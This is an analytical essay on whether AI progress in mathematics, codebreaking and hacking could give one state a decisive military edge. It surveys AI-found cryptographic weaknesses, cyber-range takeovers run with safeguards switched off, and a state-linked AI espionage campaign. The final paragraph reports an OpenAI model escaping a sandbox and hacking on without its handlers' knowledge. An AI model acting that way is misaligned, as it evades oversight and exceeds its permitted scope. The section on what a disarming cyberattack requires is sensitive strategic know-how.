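Taken with the mathematics, this refutes the claim that models can't solve truly hard problems, though they still fail at most of the hard problems people give them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

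### A jump, or a trend crossing a line?

In early December 2026, djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four, so the new annual rate is about 16 times the old record. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which reflects fame as well as difficulty, but no reasonable change to the list would eliminate a difference this large.

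The number of solutions clearly jumped, but the models may have improved gradually. Open problems are ones that people have tried and failed to solve, so a model slightly weaker than the best mathematicians will solve few of them, however much it has improved on earlier models. A slightly stronger model may solve many at once.

In an invented example, a model's ability rises by 2.5 points every month, and the model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. The table compares two sets of problems, each with an average difficulty of 100. The difficulties are close together in one set (a standard deviation of 5) and widely spread in the other (a standard deviation of 20).

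| Month | Ability | Solved, similar difficulty | Solved, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 95 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 105 | 84% | 60% |
| 8 | 110 | 98% | 69% |

Ability rises at the same steady rate throughout, but progress looks gradual on the mixed set and almost absent, then sudden, on the set of similar problems.

Long arguments have a similar effect. If a proof needs 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the proof 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. (This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches its own mistakes.)

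One way to separate a jump in ability from a landslide of this kind is to give successive models the same problem. According to a comment at Understanding AI, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried its model on the Millennium Prize problems without success. A newer model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, around the start of September, and OpenAI describes a "step change" in that model's performance. But OpenAI also spent far more on the second attempt, which used about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), and nobody has published how the older model would have done with as many.

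OpenAI's next release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, allows a fairer comparison. It announced a broad set of new results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and released papers on 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, about what Adamczewski and Bloom allowed Astra per problem. The problems were different, so the gap between 3% and 6% may mean little. It is consistent with a moderately better model working through a large backlog.

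Tao (2026) warns that mathematicians and AI are using up the supply of good open problems. Anyone can invent new problems, but solving most of them would teach us little. The number of problems being solved could therefore fall again while the models keep improving.

Military research has backlogs of unsolved problems too. If a group of these problems are about equally hard, the first state with a good enough model might solve many of them within months, even if its model is only slightly better than its rival's and the rival solves the same problems soon afterwards.

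### Is ability itself rising faster?

If AI progressed in small steps, measures of its ability would rise smoothly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes. At that pace it would have been nearly seven hours by November 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the horizon has probably grown faster than the old trend. Doubling every five months would give about 15 hours, without any single model having to make a leap.

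Capability indexes, which combine many tests into one score, are harder to interpret. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026, and Meta's Muse Wonder, released the month before, scored 44. Nobody knows whether going from 44 to 65 is a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 23 to 44, so neither a straight line nor a bend on such an index proves whether ability is growing steadily.

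The better evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their previous pace, although the estimate's range was wide and Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up in October. Doubling the pace speeds up progress without causing a sudden jump. People who expected AI to improve in small steps have been roughly right, but many of them also expected the steps to get smaller, and in mathematics and programming they have been getting bigger or coming faster.

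In its August note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR was more cautious about discovery itself. It judged that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the number of new ideas may not have. Lists of solved problems can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years before.

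### What the sceptics still have

Nearly all of these successes are on problems whose answers are easy to check. Easy checking helps in training, and it helps even more when the model is working on a new problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is over 99%. But this is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. Lean does this for proofs with very little effort, whereas testing 500 designs for an interceptor missile would require building and firing 500 missiles.

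Even in mathematics, results are not always checked automatically. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of the field.

Scores fall when graders mark the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models physics problems and marked each part of the argument separately. The models fully solved 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive published results. Without access to outside material, they fully solved 19% to 74% of the problems that changed the theoretical conditions. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The problems and grading differ from those in *TheoPhysEval*,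 so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a model that reaches the right answer through a partly wrong argument is less useful on problems where nobody knows the answer.

Some records also come from extending a known method. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve (a measure of how many independent fractional solutions its equation has) from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), a Quanta Magazine article, traces the technique to work that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Chandra and colleagues likewise describe their physics problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result.

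This objection has become weaker since the summer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he thought could not be further apart, and called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also work mostly by applying a few tricks in unexpected places. The same release included a proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis that Tim Santens had regarded as "complete science fiction", and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs, made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results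 over the past decade.

The sceptics' case is stronger on work without a clear goal. Physicists have to decide which questions matter and turn them into calculations before they can solve anything. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and they tend to suggest new problems about details that people find dull. These are impressions rather than measurements. Researchers have so far tested such abilities much less than calculation, and the abilities may improve quickly.

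It is also unclear how much any of these theorems would help a state. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. A proof that fluids can reach infinite speed in an idealised model doesn't help anyone build a quieter submarine, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that a computational shortcut does not exist. The results matter here as evidence of what the same models could do with a suitable military problem.

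### Which military problems resemble proofs?

A military problem resembles a proof if a computer can test a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and without the rival's cooperation. Below is a rough sorting of the main candidates by this test.

| Problem | How to check an answer | Like a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a program | Run the attack on a copy of the program | Yes |
| Breaking a cipher | Decrypt a test message | Yes |
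| Ruling out a type of flaw in one's own software | Run a proof checker | Yes |
| Scheduling transport and supplies | Compare the cost of the plans, if the data are right | Mostly |
| Designing a wing or an antenna | Simulate it, then build and test it | Partly |
| Picking out submarines in sonar recordings | Use recordings of known submarines | Partly |
| Intercepting missiles that release decoys | Carry out a few expensive flight tests | No |
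| Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces at once | No full rehearsal is possible | No |
| Judging whether a rival will back down | Wait for a crisis | No |
| Reorganising an army | Hold exercises for years, and perhaps fight a war | No |

If recent progress carries over to military work, it should show up first in software and codes. Success there would be only part of an operation. An attack that works on a copy of a program may fail on a rival's network if the rival has set up its machines differently or changed them since.

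Progress on partly checkable problems is the hardest to forecast, because much depends on how good the simulations are. An AI could test millions of interceptor designs against simulated decoys, which would make missile defence much more like mathematics. But designs that worked in the simulation might fail against real decoys, and the more designs the AI tried, the more likely it would be to find one that exploited an error in the simulation. A rival could also build a decoy that nobody had simulated.

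## Could AI let one state read its rivals' secrets?

Codebreaking is a military problem AI should succeed at early, because answers are easy to check. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't revealed what the weaknesses are, and nobody has publicly demonstrated reading a real message this way. If only one state had a practical attack, it could learn a great deal, but the events of 2026 suggest that it probably wouldn't be the only one for long.

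### Why encryption depends on hard mathematics

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even while strangers listen in. It gives each user a pair of related numbers, one public and one private, and is safe as long as nobody can work out the private number from the public one.

RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on factoring being hard. It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes some searching, and with numbers many hundreds of digits long the search becomes hopeless. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, by the applied mathematician Cook (2026), explains this as a kind of arithmetic on a curve that is easy to do but hard to reverse.

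Once the two computers have agreed on a key, they use a faster cipher, usually AES, to encrypt the message. The same mathematics is also used to make digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Someone who could solve the underlying problem could read messages and forge signatures.

Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has *x* bits of security if breaking it takes as much work as breaking AES with an *x*-bit key, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 256-bit elliptic curve is supposed to provide 128 bits. The security specialist Schneier (2026) notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers call a system "broken" if an attack takes less work than the system's security level implies, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice.

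A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though nobody is close to building one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The main American standards are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and rely on the difficulty of finding, roughly, the grid point nearest to a given position. Because lattice problems use different mathematics from elliptic curves, switching to them also protects against an attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.

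States have a reason to copy encrypted traffic that they can't read yet, since storage is cheap and some secrets stay valuable for decades. Three American agencies warned of this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). President Trump repeated the warning in his June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*.

### July to October: a failed candidate and two records

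*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves key strength. For a 128-bit system, that would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

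HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no system in use was at risk. But HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and any state can afford $100,000.

In September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that RSA Security had published as a challenge. The factors are public and anyone can check them by multiplying, but Lu gave few details of his method. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that he apparently did it without AI. He probably used sieving, the method behind the previous record in 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. The article's guess that Lu tried primes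 at random can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

PostQuantum.com reports that RSA-896, an 896-bit number, was factored with Claude sixteen days later. It was two to three times as hard to factor as RSA-260, by the usual estimate for the best known method.

Neither record endangers the RSA keys that people normally use, which have at least about 2,000 bits. RSA-260 has 862 bits, and Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort to factor. The records threaten only very old equipment that still uses 1,024-bit keys. Breaking one of those keys takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a state could certainly manage that.

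In October AI helped to clear up an old suspicion about the National Security Agency (NSA). The American standards institute, NIST, had published a set of elliptic curves in 2000 using constants that the NSA supplied. The agency had once planted a backdoor in a random number generator, and cryptographers feared that it had also chosen constants that secretly weakened the curves. Anthropic researchers reconstructed how an NSA employee had generated the constants and showed that he had acted in good faith. Cook notes that this took a lot of brute-force searching and doesn't imply that AI threatens encryption. The finding rules out only deliberate sabotage, not a mathematical flaw shared by all curves of that size.

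### 30 November: the lattice papers

By late November there were rumours that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, which it had shared with the government and outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models produced the research.

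The main result is a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would be faster than the known attacks on large enough lattices, but it is far slower on the ones in use. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/10) steps on a lattice of size *n*, and the new one takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. The new attack would then be slower at *n* = 100 but faster at *n* = 10,000.

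| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^26 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^102 | 2^100 |
| 4,096 | 2^410 | 2^144 |

The new attack is much worse than existing attacks when *n* is 256, about equal at 1,024 and much better at 4,096. The real standards keep *n* at 256 and add more components of that size to increase security, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack outperforms existing ones.

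The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel says that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. It expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It advises everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography and to combine systems that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat both.

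The papers are public, and nothing in use has been broken. Anthropic said the papers left it somewhat less confident in the long-run security of the two standards. It also reported no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers, and other papers in the set strengthened the case for a slower type of lattice cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, finds the results reassuring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he reasons that AI companies are evidently attacking the new standards and that these results are the best they have found.

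### 2 to 5 December: the undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies endorsed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

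The agencies didn't name the companies or the algorithms, so outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The NSA tells operators to look for several methods, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but accepts P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda infers that somebody has found a way to weaken 256-bit curves using ordinary computers. These curves include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web traffic and private messages.

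Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA hadn't approved any of the listed methods for classified systems, and that the guidance doesn't describe them as broken. The list could therefore be routine. Valsorda's reading still seems more likely, because Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense. But that is second-hand, and other people with possible inside knowledge gave different advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warning. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had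 cracked modern encryption.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They still haven't named the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how far apart in time the two discoveries were or how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

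The most specific rumour about the size of the weakness is that an *N*-bit elliptic curve may provide only *N*/3 bits of security, rather than the *N*/2 previously assumed. If so, the security of 256-bit curves would fall from 128 bits to about 85, reducing the work needed for an attack by a factor of about seven trillion. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) estimates that the energy for one attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. Cook rates factoring RSA-260 at 74 bits. An 85-bit attack would take about 2,000 times as much work, which is too much for a start-up engineer but not for a large state.

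### What would a secret break be worth?

At around $100 million per key, a state that spent $10 billion a year could break 100 keys a year. That is enough to go after a few very valuable targets but far too few to read everyone's messages, because modern systems create a new key for each connection. If the attacker could reuse work from one key to break others, breaking many keys would cost much less. Cheaper methods may also follow, since attacks tend to improve once people know they are possible.

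Forging signatures might be a better use of the money. A key that signs software updates can stay in service for years, and a state that could forge its signatures might get into every machine that accepts them.

A rival's most important military secrets would be harder to reach. American classified systems are not supposed to use 256-bit curves, and P-384 would still provide 128 bits of security if the rumour is true. Armed forces can also deliver secret keys by hand and use them with AES, which doesn't depend on factoring or elliptic curves. Diplomats, contractors, officials' personal phones and civilian infrastructure are more exposed. China's national standard for elliptic curves, SM2, also uses a 256-bit curve, so a general weakness at that size would affect both countries.

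Even excellent intelligence doesn't win a war by itself. Britain and the United States read many of Germany's and Japan's coded messages during the Second World War, and still needed years of fighting to win. Reading a rival's orders could help an attacker find its missiles, but the attacker would still have to destroy them.

Some people suspect that the NSA has had such a break for a long time. In 2015 it left P-256 off its list of algorithms for top-secret information. Wang (2026) speculates in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency already knew of an expensive but feasible attack, and that AI has now made the secret impossible to keep. The evidence is thin, because an agency that only wanted a larger safety margin would have made the same choice. But if Wang is right, the United States had the advantage to itself for up to 11 years without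 being able to dictate terms to Russia or China.

### How long would the window last?

A state can read a rival's current messages, while being the only one able to do so, for

window = the shorter of (time until a rival finds the same flaw) and (time until the targets replace their systems)

Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027. American agencies have much longer. Matishak and Martin report that the June order gives them until 2035 to finish, but that the most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they handle signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports instead that the order moved the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030. On both accounts, the most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*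 (Vought, 2026) sets out how agencies should carry out the order. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

The table gives the window in months from early December 2026, assuming that each deadline means the end of the year.

| Targets replace their systems by | Rival finds the flaw in 3 months | In 1 year | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
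| Mid-2027 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| End of 2030 | 3 | 12 | 49 |
| End of 2031 | 3 | 12 | 61 |
| End of 2035 | 3 | 12 | 109 |

If rivals are slow to find the flaw, how long one state has the attack to itself depends heavily on when the target replaces the flawed system. Replacement by mid-2027 limits that period to seven months, while waiting until 2035 could extend it to nine years. If rivals find the flaw quickly, the replacement date makes little difference.

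These dates apply to American organisations, so they limit how much a foreign state could read of American secrets. The United States' ability to read its rivals' secrets depends on how fast those rivals replace their own systems.

The usable window is shorter than the table suggests, because a state also has to turn the mathematics into a working attack. If it needed a year to build the machines, it would miss the seven-month window. But many systems will miss their deadlines. Some equipment has its cryptography built into the hardware, and the NSA warned that replacing it could be expensive. A target may also move to a system with its own flaw. Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, which could make them easier for AI to break. What happened to HAWK supports that worry.

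How quickly a rival finds the flaw depends partly on how many capable laboratories are looking for it. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that the flaw stays secret for a year is then 28% with one rival laboratory (0.9^12) and 2% with three (0.9^36).

Replacing a system doesn't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. If an embassy sent a cable over a vulnerable connection in 2024 and a rival kept a copy, the rival can read it once it can break that connection's encryption, even if the embassy moved to post-quantum cryptography in 2027. Connections that already used ML-KEM are safe. An archive loses value as its secrets go out of date, but the names of agents or the design of a warhead can matter for decades.

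The archive is also the longest-lasting part of the advantage, though other states may gain it too. Every state that has recorded traffic can read its own collection once it finds the flaw or steals the method. The first to do so can act on the contents earlier, and it may be the only one that tapped a particular cable.

A forged signature works only while some computer still accepts the old type of signature, so replacing that type everywhere ends the danger. Valsorda warns that the replacement must be complete, because an attacker needs only one old key that the system still trusts.

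### Who has the advantage so far?

The United States has been in the best position so far because both companies are American, went to the government first, and are keeping their methods secret. This gave the NSA time to study the weaknesses, and it could protect its own systems before anyone else knew. It may also know enough to exploit them, though nobody has shown that it has. A Chinese company might report its findings to Beijing alone, and people outside China might not hear about it.

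But two companies found weaknesses separately within what they call "recent months". They haven't confirmed that the weaknesses were the same, but it would be odd if one company's models kept finding flaws that similar models couldn't. Both companies noted that other countries have laboratories too. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes The Information's report that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Schneier expects this restriction to help for only a few months, until freely available models catch up.

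The warning will help rivals find the flaw. Valsorda guessed where it was within a few hours, using only the NSA's public guidance. Rumours of a solution prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a foreign laboratory can now use its models to search 256-bit curves with similar confidence that there is a flaw to find.

A government would find it hard to avoid giving this help. American banks, hospitals and companies use the same mathematics as everyone else, and they can't replace it unless somebody tells them to. A public warning also makes foreign users safer. A government could protect only its classified systems and stay silent about the rest. Soghoian argues that the American process for making such decisions favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks at all. In this case the government warned people, which started repairs worldwide within days.

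It therefore seems quite plausible that the first mover would gain some months of access to a few important targets and an early look at the archive. A decisive strategic advantage would require much more, because rivals would have to remain readable after they had learned of the danger. The main argument for a longer advantage is secrecy. If only one laboratory in the world had made the discovery and its government had told no one, the targets would still be working to their old deadlines.

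### What would a proof about P versus NP change?

*NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) mentions speculation that AI could soon settle P versus NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers it can check that quickly. Factoring is in NP because checking an answer only takes a multiplication. The question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

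If somebody proved that P equals NP and found a fast method for solving NP problems, RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, the post-quantum standards and AES would all fail. Almost the only safe messages would be those encrypted with a random key as long as the message, which the two sides had exchanged in advance. A state that alone had such a method could also use it to design weapons and plan operations.

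A proof wouldn't necessarily provide a fast method, though. It might show that one exists without identifying it. Or the method might take *n*^100 steps, which counts as fast in this theory. For a 256-bit key, that is 2^800 steps, far more than the 2^128 that breaking a 256-bit curve was supposed to require.

AI has already produced a milder shock of this kind. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving certain problems in NP takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRG mentions in a footnote that OpenAI has refuted the hypothesis, and that the refutation has led to slightly better ways of attacking some lattices with ordinary computers. The panel still recommends the lattice standards.

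Most experts expect the opposite answer, that P does not equal NP. A proof of this would change very little in practice, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard. Factoring and discrete logarithms could still be easy, as neither is thought to be among the hardest problems in NP. Nor would the proof guarantee that any particular key length is safe. If the rumour about elliptic curves is true, the attack still takes exponentially many steps, so it would work just as well even if P does not equal NP. A state could use it before anyone settles the question.

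## Could AI make a disarming cyberattack possible?

AI's military progress is easiest to see in hacking. In November 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a hardened test network in all 12 attempts, without human help. A disarming cyberattack would be far harder, because many break-ins would have to take effect simultaneously on networks whose owners are watching. No public test comes close to that. The next few years still look dangerous, because AI finds software flaws much faster than people repair them.

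### What such an attack would have to do

Mitre adapted the name "splendid first cyber strike" from a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's weapons before it can fire them.

A cyberattack that stopped the victim from retaliating with cyberattacks of its own would be very hard to achieve, because the victim's hackers can keep copies of their tools on offline drives, rent servers in other countries, and hide access in the attacker's networks years in advance. It might also be of little use, since the victim would still have its missiles, aircraft and nuclear weapons. A broader attack would make more military sense. It would paralyse the victim's communications, supply systems and air defences (or, most dangerously, its nuclear command systems) for long enough for a conventional attack to succeed.

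Either version needs five things:

1. Flaws in the right systems. A hole in a common web server is useless if the rival's air defences run something else.
2. Access to those systems, some of which have no connection to the internet.
3. Simultaneous effect. If half the targets fail first, the owners of the other half will disconnect them.
4. Secrecy. The rival must not notice the intrusions during months of preparation, or remove the flaws by chance in a routine update.
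5. Confidence. Leaders must believe the attack will work before they bet a war on it.

AI helps most with finding flaws, but it could also help with timing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that people have to plan and synchronise cyber operations well in advance, and that AI systems able to run whole operations could remove this bottleneck. AI could also ease the shortage of expert hackers, because a state can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

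More intrusions are harder to keep secret, though. If an attacker prepares 200 and each has a 99% chance of staying hidden until the day of the attack, the chance that all 200 stay hidden is only 13% (0.99^200). If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 82%. One discovery needn't ruin the plan, but it gives the rival a reason to search all its other networks.

Governments can also almost never be certain that a hacking capability is theirs alone, according to the Atlantic Council, partly because the market for such tools is opaque and different people increasingly find the same flaws. Two rival states should find the same flaws more often if they search the same software with similar models.

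### What the models can do now

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because the company lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It gave the model to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

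After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to move from machine to machine, gain more control and recover when something fails. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, tests whether models can do this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, though in only 3 of 10 attempts.

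Later models and versions did much better:

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
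| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The last three rows matter most, because Zero Energy is a different kind of test. The designers of the earlier ranges deliberately left a way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its builders didn't know about. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

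GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per takeover, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 10,000 networks like this one would cost $1.7 million, which a state could easily afford. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in July, failed every time, though the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or better prompting.

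The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the public couldn't expect the same results. But a government might well get the safeguards removed, which makes these the right figures for judging what a state could do.

Shorter tests show the same acceleration. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the test is now too easy to measure the best models.

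Rivals have some of these abilities too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The AI Security Institute found that, up to February 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. They may not have kept up with the jump in frontier models since then. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on tasks that included an intrusion into a defended network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. But Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and according to The Next Web's headline, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A rival with a weaker model may be able to make up much of the difference with good engineering.

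### How a military network differs from a test range

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. A human defender who sees something odd can cut off a machine, change every password or feed the intruder false information. A model that experiments for 15 hours, trying things that fail, may give a defender many chances to notice it.

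A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login details. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do. The next version of the range will test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

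Getting the first foothold may be the hardest part of attacking a military network. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, the complete separation of a network from the outside world. Attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on portable drives around 2009 and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Such an operation depends on a person or a supplier carrying something inside at the right time. An attacker might manage that at one plant, but doing it at 50 bases in the same week would be much harder, and a better AI model wouldn't help much.

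However, some networks are less isolated than their owners think. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* mentions an OpenAI model that escaped from a supposedly secure sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and kept hacking outside it without its handlers' knowledge. A sandbox isn't an air gap, but a general could also be wrong to believe that a network is isolated.

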